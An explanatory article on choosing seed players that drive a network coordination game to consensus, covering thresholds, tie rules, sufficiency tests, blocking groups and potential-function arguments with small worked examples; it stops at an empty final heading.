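# Choosing seed players that bring a network coordination game to consensus

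## What is a seed set in a network coordination game?

A network coordination game is a model of people, firms or machines that each gain by doing what their neighbours do. Each player is a node in the network and picks one action, 0 or 1, which it must use with all its neighbours. Colleagues choosing between two incompatible file formats play such a game, as do friends choosing a messaging app. Suppose everybody plays 0 and an outside party, perhaps a firm with free copies to give away, can fix a few players on 1 permanently. Those players are the seed set. Some of their neighbours may then find it worthwhile to switch to 1, followed by some of those neighbours' own neighbours. This spread either stops partway or reaches the whole network.

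The problem is to find which seed sets lead every other player to adopt the seeds' action, and how few players such a set can contain. This minimum size is also useful outside marketing. In *Optimal Targeting in Super-Modular Games*, Como, Durand and Fagnani (2022) interpret it as a measure of resilience, because an existing convention is harder to overturn when an outsider has to capture more players.

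### Payoffs and the threshold

Easley and Kleinberg (2010) give the textbook version of the game in *Cascading Behavior in Networks*. A player's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from each of its links. If two linked players both play 1, each receives $a > 0$ from that link. If both play 0, each receives $b > 0$, and if their actions differ, each receives 0.

Take a player with $d$ neighbours, a share $p$ of whom play 1. Action 1 earns it $pda$ and action 0 earns it $(1-p)db$, so action 1 is at least as good whenever

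$$p \ge \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

The fraction on the right is the player's threshold, the share of its neighbours that must play 1 for 1 to be worth choosing. The threshold is 2/5 when $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, and 1/2 when the payoffs are equal. Equal payoffs give the majority game, in which a player wants to agree with as many neighbours as possible.

The payoff for a mismatch is set to zero only for convenience. In *Contagion*, Stephen Morris (1997) allows any payoffs that make matching a neighbour better than not matching, and finds that a single critical share still determines every choice. Two games with the same critical share therefore produce the same behaviour, even if their payoffs differ. Como and his co-authors also let thresholds vary between players and give links different weights, but most of the difficulty is already present in the majority game.

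### Best responses and ties

An action is a best response for a player if it pays at least as much as the alternative, given what the player's neighbours are playing. The only best response is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, and exactly at the threshold both actions are best responses. When every player is playing a best response, nobody can gain by switching alone, and the network is at a Nash equilibrium. Everyone playing 0 is always an equilibrium, and so is everyone playing 1, because a player who switched alone would match none of its neighbours. Many networks also have equilibria in which one region plays 1 and another plays 0, and a seed set has to keep the network from getting stuck in one of these.

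Under *weak majority*, a player may adopt action 1 once at least half of its neighbours have adopted it, so a tie permits adoption. Under *strict majority*, a player adopts only when more than half of its neighbours have. The two rules differ only at players with an even number of neighbours, because a player with an odd number can never face a tie. Easley and Kleinberg settle ties in favour of the new action. In computer science, Nicola Santoro and co-authors call these rules simple and strong majority.

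In Durand, Como and Fagnani (2019), *Controlling network coordination games*, one randomly chosen player moves at each step. That player switches to a best response to its neighbours' current actions, or picks at random between the two actions if they tie. Players don't try to predict how the network will change. Seeds never change their action. Random choice at ties is one way to implement weak majority, and it means a tied player can adopt, fall back to 0 and adopt again. Under strict majority, a tied player chooses 0.

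### Sufficient, minimal and smallest

Because actions can keep changing at ties, Durand and colleagues define success through probability. A seed set is *sufficient* if best responses lead everyone to play 1 with probability one, whatever the other players' starting actions. The set of all players is sufficient, so every network has at least one sufficient set. A sufficient set is *minimal* if removing any seed makes it insufficient, and *smallest* if no sufficient set in the network has fewer seeds. The control literature calls a smallest set "optimal". Adding seeds to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, so minimality can be tested by removing each seed individually.

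A smallest set is always minimal. The converse fails, and there is a trap on the way to seeing why.

Suppose four players, numbered 1 to 4 in order, form a ring and follow weak majority. Each has two neighbours, so one adopting neighbour makes a tie, which is enough for a player to adopt. Player 1 alone is therefore a sufficient seed set. Players 2 and 4 can adopt because player 1 is their neighbour, and then player 3 can adopt because players 2 and 4 are its neighbours.

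One way to find a small seed set is to work backwards. We start with all four players as seeds and release them one by one, each time choosing a player that still has at least half of its neighbours in the set. The remaining seeds are sufficient, since the released players can adopt again in reverse order. We first release player 2, whose neighbours 1 and 3 are both seeds, and then player 4 for the same reason. This leaves players 1 and 3, who sit opposite each other. Neither can be released, because both of their neighbours are no longer seeds.

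The set of players 1 and 3 is not minimal, because player 1 suffices alone. The backward procedure does not remove player 3 because it tests whether a released seed would adopt *at once*, and player 3 would adopt only after players 2 and 4 had done so. A theorem in Durand and colleagues' 2019 paper wrongly equates the minimal sets with the sets at which backward removal stops, although a figure in the same paper shows a counterexample. Como and colleagues keep only the claim that backward removal cannot shrink a minimal set, which is true, and use the ring of four to show that a set at which backward removal stops need not be minimal.

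A minimal seed set is not always the smallest one. One example is a star, in which a central player is linked to four outer players who have no other links. Zehmakan (2019), in *Tight Bounds on the Minimum Size of a Dynamic Monopoly*, notes that the centre of a star is sufficient alone at any threshold, since it is each outer player's only neighbour. Under weak majority, two outer players also suffice. The centre sees two adopters among its four neighbours, adopts on the tie, and brings in the remaining two. If either seed is removed, the centre sees only one adopter and stays on 0. The pair is therefore minimal, but twice the size of the smallest set.

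The gap can be much wider. In *Minimal percolating sets in bootstrap percolation*, Robert Morris studies a related rule on square grids, under which a player adopts once two neighbours have, regardless of how many neighbours it has. He shows that some minimal sets fill a sizeable share of the grid. For the same kind of fixed-number rule, *Minimal percolating sets for mutating infectious diseases* (2019) includes a small tree with one minimal set of three players and another of five. Pruning a seed set until no more players can be removed therefore doesn't guarantee that its size is close to the smallest possible.

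### Eight players in two groups

A small network illustrates most of the theory. Players a1, a2, a3 and a4 are all linked to one another, as are players b1, b2, b3 and b4, and a single link joins a4 to b1. (The letters label the groups and are unrelated to the payoffs.) The network has eight players and 13 links, six inside each group and one between them. The two bridge players, a4 and b1, have four neighbours each and the others have three, so only the bridge players can face a tie.

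If all the a-players play 1 and all the b-players play 0, no player wants to switch, because a4 and b1 each agree with three of their four neighbours. This split is an equilibrium, so a seed set that wins over one group may not win over the other.

Under weak majority three seeds suffice, for instance a1, a2 and b2. The other five can then adopt in this order:

| Player | Neighbours already on 1 | Share |
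|---|---|---|
| a3 | a1, a2 | 2 of 3 |
| a4 | a1, a2, a3 | 3 of 4 |
| b1 | a4, b2 | 2 of 4, a tie |
| b3 | b1, b2 | 2 of 3 |
| b4 | b1, b2, b3 | 3 of 3 |

Two seeds are too few. A group with no seed never starts adopting, because only its bridge player has a neighbour outside the group, and that is one neighbour in four. Each group therefore needs one of the two seeds. If a group's seed is its bridge player, the other three players each have one adopter among three neighbours and do not adopt, so neither seed can be a bridge player. The next player to adopt in each group would then have to be the bridge player, who reaches a tie only after the opposite bridge player adopts. Since a4 and b1 each need the other to adopt first, neither does.

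Requiring a strict majority raises the number of seeds needed from three to four. With a1, a2 and b2 as seeds, the whole a-group still adopts, but only two of b1's four neighbours do. Because b1 no longer switches at a tie, the spread ends with five players on 1. In any group with a single seed, the bridge player has at most two adopters among its four neighbours, and every other non-seed has at most one among three. Each group therefore needs two seeds, and four in total are enough, for instance a1, a2, b2 and b3.

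Which players become seeds also matters. Easley and Kleinberg work through a network of 17 players with a threshold of 2/5, in which two seeds win over five others before the spread stops. Persuading player 12 or 13 as well would bring in everyone from 11 to 17, while persuading 11 or 14 instead would gain only that player. Making the product slightly better would also restart the spread, without any further seeds, because raising $a$ from 3 to 4 lowers the threshold to 1/3.

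### Where the question came from

Thresholds entered social science in a model without a network, where each person responds to the whole crowd. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. If the thresholds run from 0 to 99, one person at each value, the person with threshold 0 starts and everyone else joins in turn. If the person with threshold 1 has threshold 2 instead, only one person riots, though the two crowds are almost identical.

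Networks came in from two directions. In distributed computing, where machines vote to mask one another's failures, the worry was that a few faulty machines could outvote their neighbours. Bermond and Peleg, in *The Power of Small Coalitions in Graphs*, asked how many nodes a coalition can control at a single stroke by making up the majority of their neighbours. Repeating the vote round after round turns this into a question about spreading. A set whose colour eventually takes over the network is a *dynamic monopoly*, or dynamo, and Berger (1999), in *Dynamic monopolies of constant size*, credits Peleg with asking how small one can be. (In that version the starting nodes vote like everybody else and may change colour.)

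In economics, Stephen Morris (2000) used a game to study when an action can spread from a finite group to everyone in an infinite population. On an infinite line, where each player has two neighbours, it can do so exactly when the threshold is at most 1/2, and no network allows this at a higher threshold. Morris also found that groups whose members have most of their links to one another stop the spread. In *Network Threshold Games*, Langtry, Taylor and Zhang (2024) describe two lines of work that followed. The larger one, like Morris, counts adopters as a share of a player's neighbours, while the other counts the absolute number of adopters.

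In 2019, Durand, Como and Fagnani framed the choice of seeds in the majority game as a control problem: given a finite network, find the fewest players to hold on 1 so that everyone else follows. They call any seed set that achieves this a "sufficient control set". Computer scientists had already been studying closely related problems under the name target set selection, and the terms still vary. *The Parameterized Complexity of Problems on Outer k-Planar Graphs* (2026) calls the initial players seeds and a successful set of them a target set. *Minimum Contagious Sets in Trees with Degree-Proportional Thresholds* (2026) calls such a set contagious, and in bootstrap percolation, which began in statistical physics, it is said to percolate. The survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) uses both "conversion set" and "dynamo", while *Control of Complex Social Systems via Committed Minorities and Opinion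 Broadcast* (2026) uses "committed minorities".

Because these literatures use nearly interchangeable names for different models, anyone applying a theorem from one to another has to check whether the threshold is a share or a fixed number, what happens at a tie, and whether seeds can switch back. Zehmakan treats the last difference explicitly, and it can greatly change the number of seeds needed. On a ring where a player adopts only if both neighbours have, seeding every second player is enough if adopters never switch back, but every player must be seeded if they can.

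The best-known paper in the area, *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003), fixes the number of seeds in advance and looks for the placement that produces the most adopters. A firm with ten free samples to hand out has this problem. Durand and colleagues instead study the problem of a firm that needs every customer and wants to know how many samples that will take.

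Kempe and colleagues also drew the thresholds at random and maximised the average spread. Their method depends on this randomness, because it means that, on average, a seed adds less the more seeds there already are, so repeatedly picking the best next seed works well. With fixed thresholds, a later seed can add more than an earlier one. In the eight-player network under weak majority, a1 alone wins over nobody, a1 and a2 together end with four adopters, and adding b2 brings the total to eight, so the three seeds add one, three and four adopters in turn.

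Durand and colleagues call the two problems independent, meaning that solving one does not solve the other. That is a little too strong for fixed thresholds, because someone who could find the best placement exactly for every number of seeds could also find the smallest number at which the spread reaches everyone. But the method of Kempe and colleagues gives approximate answers about the average spread, and a placement that reaches nearly everyone on average may still leave a whole group on 0.

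## How can one tell whether a seed set is sufficient?

The test starts with the seeds on 1 and everyone else on 0. Players on 0 for whom 1 is a best response are switched to 1, one at a time, until none remain. The seed set is sufficient exactly when everyone ends up on 1.

In the eight-player network under weak majority, every player needs two adopting neighbours. The test requires only a running count of adopting neighbours for each non-seed. With a1, a2 and b2 as seeds, the counts change as follows.

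| Latest adopter | a3 | a4 | b1 | b3 | b4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a3 | on 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a4 | on 1 | on 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| b1 | on 1 | on 1 | on 1 | 2 | 2 |
| b3 | on 1 | on 1 | on 1 | on 1 | 3 |
| b4 | on 1 | on 1 | on 1 | on 1 | on 1 |

Everyone adopts, so the three seeds are sufficient. If a1 and a2 are the only seeds, a3 and a4 still adopt, but b1 has only one adopting neighbour and the other b-players have none, so the test stops with every b-player still playing 0.

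This simple test is enough because of one property of coordination games. Without that property, the test might fail for three reasons. It tries only one starting state, but a sufficient set has to produce consensus from all of them. Tied players can switch back to 0 in the real process but not in the test. The test also doesn't specify whom to switch when several players are ready, and a different choice might lead to a different final state.

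### More adopters never make adopting less attractive

Take a player with $d$ neighbours, $k$ of whom play 1. Moving from 0 to 1 changes its payoff by

$$ka - (d-k)b = k(a+b) - db,$$

which grows with $k$. So if 1 is a best response to some set of adopters, it remains one after more players have joined them. This property is monotonicity.

Como and colleagues consider all two-action games with this property, known as super-modular games or games of strategic complements. Links may run in only one direction, and payoffs may depend on people outside a player's neighbourhood. In *Control and spread of contagion in networks with global effects*, Higgins and Sabarwal (2023) add a benefit that rises with the share of non-neighbours playing 1, as when a social network displays what is trending. Monotonicity still holds with this addition.

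**The order in which players switch does not affect who ends up adopting.** Suppose two people run the test on the same seeds in different orders, and some player adopts in the first run but stays on 0 in the second. Let $x$ be the earliest such player in the first run. Everyone who adopted before $x$ in the first run also adopts in the second. Those players were enough to make 1 a best response for $x$, so by monotonicity the final adopters of the second run are enough too, and the second run would not have stopped while $x$ was on 0. Hence everyone who adopts in the first run adopts in the second, and the same argument gives the reverse. In the eight-player network, the order a4, b1, b4, b3, a3 gives the same result as the one in the table.

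A run that starts with extra seeds still brings in every player who adopted without them. Como and colleagues prove this by taking the adoption order for the smaller seed set and crossing out the players who have become seeds. Each remaining player sees at least as many adopters at its turn as it did before, so it still adopts.

**Reversals can be removed.** Suppose a sequence of best responses leads from the seeds alone to universal adoption, but some players switch to 1, drop back at a tie and later return. List the non-seeds by the time each *first* switched to 1, and ignore all other moves. When a player first switched, everybody then on 1 was either a seed or already on the list. If the players now adopt in the order of the list, with nobody dropping back, that player sees all the same adopters and perhaps some more. Action 1 is therefore a best response again, and the list is an adoption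 order. (Each adopter on it gains or breaks even, so the potential, which changes by exactly the mover's gain, never falls along the way.)

### One adoption order makes consensus certain

Suppose the test succeeds and produces an adoption order for all $r$ non-seeds, and Durand and colleagues' random process starts in any state where the seeds play 1. If we remove everyone who already plays 1 from the order, the rest of it still works, because extra adopters never make 1 less attractive to the remaining players.

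At each move, the process picks the next player in the order with probability $1/r$, and that player then chooses 1 with certainty or, at a tie, with probability 1/2. From any state, the network therefore reaches universal adoption within the next $r$ moves with probability at least

$$\varepsilon = \left(\frac{1}{2r}\right)^r.$$

This number may be tiny, but it is the same after every failure, so the probability of still not having reached consensus after $t$ rounds of $r$ moves is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^t$, which shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. Once everyone plays 1, the network stays there, because any player would lose by switching. Como and colleagues note an exception when some player is indifferent between its actions whatever the others do. That player keeps switching forever, so the network settles into a set of states instead of a single one.

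The bound can prove that consensus is certain, but it doesn't usefully predict how long consensus takes. With five non-seeds, as in the eight-player example, it guarantees only a 1 in 100,000 chance of success in every five moves. Starting from the seeds alone, the actual process needs fewer than 30 moves on average. The a-group takes at most ten and the b-group another 20, mostly because b1 adopts only when a tie breaks in favor of adopting, and it can switch back until b3 or b4 joins it.

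If the test stalls, the seeds are not sufficient. Suppose the random process starts with only the seeds on 1. The first player to adopt among those the test left on 0 would see no more adopters than it saw at the end of the test, when 1 was not a best response. So none of these players ever adopts. From this starting state, the probability of consensus is therefore one if the test moves every player to 1 and zero if it stalls.

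Stephen Morris argues that the exact timing of moves does not affect contagion, provided that players switch only to best responses and keep getting chances to revise. Simultaneous moves can cause cycles that look like a counterexample, but holding a seed player on 1 can prevent them. In the ring of four, if players 1 and 3 start on 1 and everybody moves at once, all four swap actions in every round and never settle. If player 1 is held on 1, players 2 and 4 adopt 1 in the first round while player 3 drops to 0. If ties go to 1, everyone is on 1 after the second round.

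### Cohesive groups are the only obstacle

With a1 and a2 as seeds, the spread stops at the b-group because its members have nearly all their links to one another.

Let $\theta$ be the threshold. A seed set is insufficient exactly when the non-seeds contain a *blocking group*, a group in which every member has more than a share $1-\theta$ of its neighbours inside the group. Morris proved a version of this for infinite populations. Higgins and Sabarwal credit the finite version to a 2008 book by Jackson, and Easley and Kleinberg give a short proof.

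If the non-seeds contain a blocking group, none of its members ever adopts. Suppose some did. When the first of them adopted, all its neighbours who had already adopted would be outside the group. But fewer than a share $\theta$ of its neighbours are outside, so action 1 would not be a best response and it would not have adopted.

If the seeds fail, the test stops with some players still on 0. Each of them has less than a share $\theta$ of its neighbours on 1, so more than a share $1-\theta$ of its neighbours are among the players still on 0. These players therefore form a blocking group.

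In Easley and Kleinberg's network of 17 players, where the threshold is 2/5, a group blocks the spread if each member has more than 3/5 of its neighbours inside the group. The ten players left on 0 form two groups in which everyone has at least 2/3 of their neighbours inside. A slightly better product restarted the spread because it lowered the threshold to 1/3. A group then blocks only if each member has more than 2/3 of its neighbours inside, and neither group meets that condition.

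Ties change the condition slightly. Under strict majority, a group blocks if each member has at least half its neighbours inside the group, while under weak majority each member needs more than half. With a1, a2 and b2 as seeds in the eight-player network, the trio b1, b3 and b4 blocks under strict majority, because it contains two of b1's four neighbours and two of the three neighbours that b3 and b4 each have. It doesn't block under weak majority, because b1 has only half its neighbours inside.

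If players have different thresholds, each member of a blocking group has to meet its own requirement. Zaker (2012), in *Generalized degeneracy, dynamic monopolies and maximum degenerate subgraphs*, uses a version of the condition in which each player needs a given number of adopting neighbours. A player with $d$ neighbours who needs $\tau$ adopters can have at most $d-\tau$ neighbours who adopt after it, so if the adoption order is reversed, at most $d-\tau$ neighbours come before it. Graph theorists call the existence of such an ordering degeneracy, and Zaker proves that a seed set succeeds exactly when the network of non-seeds has one.

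When every player has three neighbours and follows the majority, a seed set is sufficient exactly when every cycle in the network contains a seed. A player in such a network adopts only after two of its neighbours have, so a group of non-seeds is blocking if each member has at least two neighbours in the group. A cycle of non-seeds meets this condition. Conversely, every blocking group contains a cycle, because one can keep walking from member to member without turning back, and in a finite group the walk must eventually return to a member already visited.

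### Finding the blocking group without searching for it

The blocking-group condition can be checked without going through every subgroup of the non-seeds. Como and colleagues, like Higgins and Sabarwal, consider it of limited computational use because checking it as written does require going through them all, and 30 non-seeds have more than a billion subgroups.

The players still on 0 when the test ends form a blocking group. Members of a blocking group never adopt, so this group contains every other blocking group. One run of the test therefore finds the largest blocking group without searching through subgroups.

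Como and colleagues bound the computation by counting best-response checks. Rechecking every remaining non-seed after each adoption takes at most $r(r+1)/2$ checks for $r$ non-seeds, or 465 for 30 non-seeds. Higgins and Sabarwal count the sets of players examined, at most one per non-seed, and describe this as a reduction from exponential to linear. But examining a set means checking each of its members, so the number of best-response checks is still quadratic in the worst case.

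Keeping counts, as in the table above, avoids the repeated checks. When a player adopts, the procedure adds one to the count of each of its neighbours and queues any neighbour whose count has just reached the number it needs. Each player adopts at most once, so the procedure uses each link at most twice, once from each end. The eight-player network has 13 links, so it needs at most 26 additions. In a connected network, the running time is roughly proportional to the number of links.

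Network analysts use almost the same procedure to find *cores*. A $k$-core is the largest group whose members each have at least $k$ neighbours inside it. Repeatedly deleting everyone with fewer than $k$ remaining neighbours leaves exactly the $k$-core, and the algorithm in *An O(m) Algorithm for Cores Decomposition of Networks* relies on this fact. In the sufficiency test, each adoption likewise deletes a player who has too few neighbours left among the non-adopters, except that the number required varies from player to player. *Generalized Cores* extends the method to other measures of how strongly a player belongs to a group, but the extended version is somewhat slower.

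A small change to the test also shows how much room for error a seed set has. Higgins and Sabarwal start with the threshold at 1 and let adoption spread. Whenever it stalls, they lower the threshold just enough for one more player to adopt and continue from there. Because of monotonicity, they never have to start again from the seeds. The final threshold is the highest at which the seed set is still sufficient.

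Suppose the seeds are a1, a2 and b2. As the threshold is lowered, a3 adopts at 2/3 and a4 follows. No other player adopts until the threshold reaches 1/2, when b1 adopts, followed by b3 and b4. These seeds are therefore sufficient at any threshold up to 1/2, but not above it. Adding b3 as a fourth seed raises this limit to 2/3, while using only a1 and a2 lowers it to 1/4.

Higgins and Sabarwal ran this procedure 1,782,000 times on artificial networks of 1,000 players with randomly chosen seeds. They found that a given number of seeds spreads less easily in a more densely linked network, because the seeds make up a smaller share of each player's neighbours.

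### When universal adoption is the only equilibrium left

Fixing the seeds on 1 leaves a game among the remaining players, and universal adoption is always an equilibrium of that game. If players are never indifferent between actions, a seed set is sufficient exactly when there is no other equilibrium. When players can be indifferent, only one direction of this equivalence still holds.

If the test stalls, the players still on 0 strictly prefer 0, and 1 is still a best response for everyone who adopted it, so the network is at an equilibrium in which some players are on 0. Therefore, if universal adoption is the only equilibrium left, the test cannot stall and the seeds are sufficient.

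For the other direction, suppose the seeds are sufficient but there is a second equilibrium, in which a group $G$ plays 0. Since 0 is a best response for each member of $G$, at least a share $1-\theta$ of that member's neighbours must also be in $G$. If no player can face a tie, the share is strictly more than $1-\theta$. Then $G$ is a blocking group, so the seeds are not sufficient, a contradiction. In the majority game, therefore, a seed set is sufficient exactly when there is only one equilibrium, provided every player has an odd number of neighbours.

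A seed set can be sufficient even when the game has an equilibrium without consensus. In the ring of four, player 1 is a sufficient seed set under weak majority. But if the other three players are on 0, players 2 and 4 are tied and player 3 strictly prefers 0, so nobody gains by switching. The eight-player network with seeds a1, a2 and b2 also has such an equilibrium. If the a-group is on 1 and b1, b3 and b4 are on 0, then b1 is tied and the other two strictly prefer 0. The random process eventually leaves this state, because b1 will at some point choose 1 and stay there long enough for b3 or b4 to follow. If b1 always kept its current action at a tie, the network would remain in this state forever.

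Running the test with the strict rule, under which a tied player stays on 0, detects these extra equilibria. If the strict test stalls, everyone left on 0 has 0 as a best response, so the stopping point is an equilibrium. If it reaches everyone, there is no group of non-seeds in which every member has at least a share $1-\theta$ of their neighbours inside the group. Universal adoption is therefore the only equilibrium with the seeds on 1 exactly when the seeds pass the *strict* test. The eight-player network needs four seeds to pass it, while three are sufficient under weak majority. Higgins and Sabarwal avoid this discrepancy by requiring a tied player to choose 1 in equilibrium. With that definition, an equilibrium with the seeds on 1 and some other players on 0 exists exactly when the ordinary test stalls.

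*On Influence, Stable Behavior, and the Most Influential Individuals in Networks* (Irfan and Ortiz, 2013) defines influence in terms of a unique equilibrium. Players in its *influence games* choose between 1 and −1, and one player's influence on another can be negative, so a player may prefer to differ from some of its neighbours. Given a desired equilibrium, a set of players is influential if no other equilibrium has those players making the same choices. The smallest such set is one natural choice for the "most influential" players.

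This definition does not refer to adoption orders, or to any account of how the players reach the outcome. Irfan and Ortiz have in mind settings such as the US Congress, where outsiders can observe a vote but can rarely reconstruct the bargaining that produced it. They illustrate the definition with a small majority game in which tied players may choose either action. Fixing players 1, 2 and 3 on 1 leaves two equilibria, while fixing only players 1 and 6, at the edges of the network, leaves universal adoption as the only one. (The trio does not contain the pair, so this is consistent with the rule that adding seeds never hurts.)

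In a coordination game, a tied player may choose either action, so an influential set for universal adoption is a seed set that passes the strict test. This test can require more seeds than weak majority does, but its prediction does not depend on how ties are broken. The prediction does assume that the players reach some equilibrium.

Irfan and Ortiz point out that when no influence is negative, one can check whether the equilibrium is unique by running best responses twice, once with everyone starting low and once with everyone starting high, and seeing whether both runs end in the same place. In a coordination game with fixed seeds, the high run starts at universal adoption and stays there. The strict test is therefore whether the low run also reaches universal adoption when tied players stay where they are.

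Negative influences break monotonicity because one more player choosing 1 can lead another to abandon it. Adding a seed may therefore do harm, and the outcome may depend on who moves first. Irfan and Ortiz prove that, in these games, it is co-NP-complete to decide whether having a given set of players choose 1 leaves exactly one equilibrium. No method can decide this quickly on every network unless P = NP, which would mean, contrary to what is conjectured, that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

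## What does the potential function prove?

The sufficiency test needs only monotonicity. In their 2019 proof, Durand and colleagues also used a potential, one number for the whole network that changes by exactly the mover's gain whenever one player switches. In the majority game, the potential is the number of links whose two ends play the same action. If the network has $m$ links and $B$ of them are boundary links, with an adopter at one end and a non-adopter at the other, then

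$$\Phi = m - B.$$

Suppose a player with $d$ neighbours, $k$ of them adopters, switches from 0 to 1. It agreed with $d-k$ neighbours before and agrees with $k$ now, so its payoff changes by $k-(d-k) = 2k-d$. Agreement on all other links is unchanged, so $\Phi$ also changes by $2k-d$. A switch back to 0 reverses both signs.

*Coordination Games on Graphs* (2015) notes that half the players' total payoff is a potential, even when links have different weights. This works because a link is worth the same to both players it connects. A player who gains 2 by switching therefore also raises its neighbours' combined payoff by 2. Halving the total counts each agreeing link once instead of twice.

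### Unequal payoffs, biases and seeds

If two linked adopters each earn $a$ and two linked non-adopters each earn $b$, the potential is $a$ times the number of links between adopters plus $b$ times the number between non-adopters. More generally, let $x_i$ be player $i$'s action, let $W_{ij}$ be the weight that $i$ and $j$ both put on their link, and let $c_i$ be a bonus that $i$ gets for playing 1 whatever the others do. The potential is then

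$$\Phi = \sum_{\text{links } ij} W_{ij}\,[x_i = x_j] \;+\; \sum_i c_i x_i,$$

where the bracket is 1 if the two actions match and 0 otherwise. Player $i$'s threshold is $(w_i - c_i)/2w_i$, with $w_i$ the total weight of its links. Unequal payoffs are a special case. With $a=3$ and $b=2$, a player behaves as if it had a bonus of one fifth of a link per neighbour, which gives the familiar threshold of 2/5.

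Arditti, Como and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibria and learning dynamics in mixed network coordination/anti-coordination games*, write this function in terms of individual thresholds. (Their formula is exact if the sum takes each link once. If it takes every pair in both orders, the link part doubles and the threshold part does not, and the identity fails for any threshold other than 1/2.)

The identity still holds when the seeds are fixed on action 1, because it concerns a switch by one player and the seeds never switch. Arditti and colleagues show that links to fixed players act like biases in the game among the rest. In the eight-player network with b2 as a seed, b1 has three non-seed neighbours and a permanent bonus of one link for action 1. It needs one adopter among those three neighbours, so its threshold in the remaining game is 1/3.

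### Why play settles

In the majority game, a switch that strictly benefits the mover raises $\Phi$ by at least 1, because $2k-d$ is a whole number. Since $\Phi$ can't exceed $m$, play stops after at most as many switches as there were boundary links at the start, provided tied players keep their current action. At that point nobody can gain by switching, so play has reached an equilibrium.

If players choose at random when tied, the potential still never falls and can rise at most $m$ times, so there is a last rise. After it, the network can't keep returning to states in which some player could gain, because each visit gives that player a fixed chance of moving next and raising $\Phi$ again. So with probability one, the network visits only equilibria from some time on.

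The game may keep moving among states of equal potential. For example, suppose a player has two neighbours, one in a tight group settled on 1 and the other in a tight group settled on 0. That player is always tied and keeps choosing at random.

The argument also holds only when players move one at a time. The alternating ring of four never settles under simultaneous moves. Each player would gain 2 by switching alone, but when all four switch together, nobody gains and $\Phi$ stays at 0. If tied players keep their action, simultaneous play always ends in a fixed state or in an alternation between two states, a result of Goles and Olivos cited in *Random Majority Opinion Diffusion* (Zehmakan, 2023).

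### The 2019 theorem

Durand and colleagues prove that a seed set is sufficient exactly when the non-seeds can adopt one by one without ever lowering the potential. They call such a sequence a "monotone crusade", a notion that appeared earlier in work by Drakopoulos, Ozdaglar and Tsitsiklis on curing epidemics in networks.

By the identity, adopting is a best response for a player exactly when it does not lower $\Phi$. A monotone crusade is therefore an adoption order described in terms of the potential, and the proof already given for adoption orders applies. By monotonicity, removing the reversals from any successful run gives a crusade, and play can follow that crusade from any starting state.

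With a1, a2 and b2 as seeds, the eight-player network has this crusade:

| Latest adopter | Its neighbours on 1 | Change in potential | Potential | Boundary links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | | 6 | 7 |
| a3 | 2 of 3 | +1 | 7 | 6 |
| a4 | 3 of 4 | +2 | 9 | 4 |
| b1 | 2 of 4 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| b3 | 2 of 3 | +1 | 10 | 3 |
| b4 | 3 of 3 | +3 | 13 | 0 |

Switching b1 leaves the potential at 9, so what happens next depends on the tie rule. Under weak majority, b1 may adopt, and if it does, later switches raise the potential to 13. Under strict majority, b1 stays on 0 and the potential remains at 9.

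### Settling is not the same as consensus

If we drop b2 and seed only a1 and a2, the potential starts at 9, higher than with three seeds. It rises to 10 when a3 adopts and to 12 when a4 does. It then stops, because only one of b1's four neighbours has adopted and b1's adoption would lower $\Phi$ to 10. Only one boundary link remains, but half the players are on 0 and will stay there.

So a high potential doesn't mean that consensus on 1 is near. The potential is already at its maximum of 13 when everyone is on 0 and no seeds have been chosen. The existence of a potential proves that play settles at an equilibrium, but not which one, and a network can have many.

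Monotonicity supplies that part of the theorem. Neither of its two uses in the proof depends on the height of the potential, only on whether the mover gains, breaks even or loses. (The height starts to matter when players sometimes err, since a mistake can then take the network downhill.)

A game may have either property without the other. If every player prefers to differ from its neighbours, the same count with its sign reversed is a potential, so play settles when players switch one at a time. But each new adopter then makes adoption less attractive to its neighbours, and we can no longer use a run that starts with only the seeds on 1 to draw conclusions about other starting states. Mixing the two kinds of player can destroy both properties. Arditti and colleagues give the smallest example, with one player who wants to match and one who wants to mismatch. At least one of them always wants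 to switch, so there is no equilibrium in which each player picks a definite action.

### One-way links

People often pay attention to others who pay none to them, as followers do with a celebrity. The potential generally disappears in such networks.

Suppose player $i$ puts weight $W_{ij}$ on matching $j$, and $j$ puts weight $W_{ji}$ on matching $i$. Now $i$ adopts, then $j$ adopts, then $i$ drops back, then $j$ drops back. The network is back in its starting state, so an exact potential would have to return to its starting value, and the movers' four payoff gains would have to add up to zero. They add up to $2W_{ji} - 2W_{ij}$, so an exact potential requires the two weights to be equal.

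Unequal weights are sometimes harmless, because rescaling one player's payoffs can make them equal without altering its choices. No rescaling helps when three players follow one another in a circle. Let player 2 copy player 1, player 3 copy player 2, and player 1 copy player 3. Start with only player 1 on 1 and let the players revise in the order 2, 1, 3, over and over. Writing the three actions side by side, the network goes through

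$$100 \to 110 \to 010 \to 011 \to 001 \to 101 \to 100.$$

Each of these six switches benefits the player who makes it, yet the network ends up back where it began. No number can rise at all six steps and also return to its starting value.

Play still settles under random revision. *Robust Coordination of Linear Threshold Dynamics on Directed Weighted Networks* (Arditti, Como and colleagues, 2021) proves this from monotonicity. From any state, players on 0 who strictly prefer 1 can switch until none remain, and then players on 1 who strictly prefer 0 can switch until none remain. Players only leave 1 in the second phase, so no player on 0 comes to prefer 1. The final state is therefore an equilibrium, and with $n$ players, reaching it takes at most $2n$ switches. Since such a path exists from every state, random revision eventually completes one with probability one. Play then stops, because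 a tied player keeps its action in this model.

The two arguments differ in whether the order of moves matters. With two-way links and no moves at ties, every sequence of strict improvements ends. With one-way links there is always a sequence that ends, but some orders of moves can keep the three players in the circle switching forever.

A seed removes that danger in the circle. If player 1 is held on action 1, player 2 switches to action 1 at its next turn and stays there, and player 3 then does the same. In their 2022 paper, Como and colleagues prove the theorem for all supermodular games by requiring that the mover's own payoff, rather than the potential, not fall. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so the theorem also covers one-way links, unequal weights and individual biases.

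With two actions, the up-then-down route always leads to an equilibrium, but this depends on players having only two. *Coordination Games on Weighted Directed Graphs* (2019) considers coordination games in which players may have more than two options. In those games, even simple networks of one-way links can have no equilibrium.

### When opinions change along with actions

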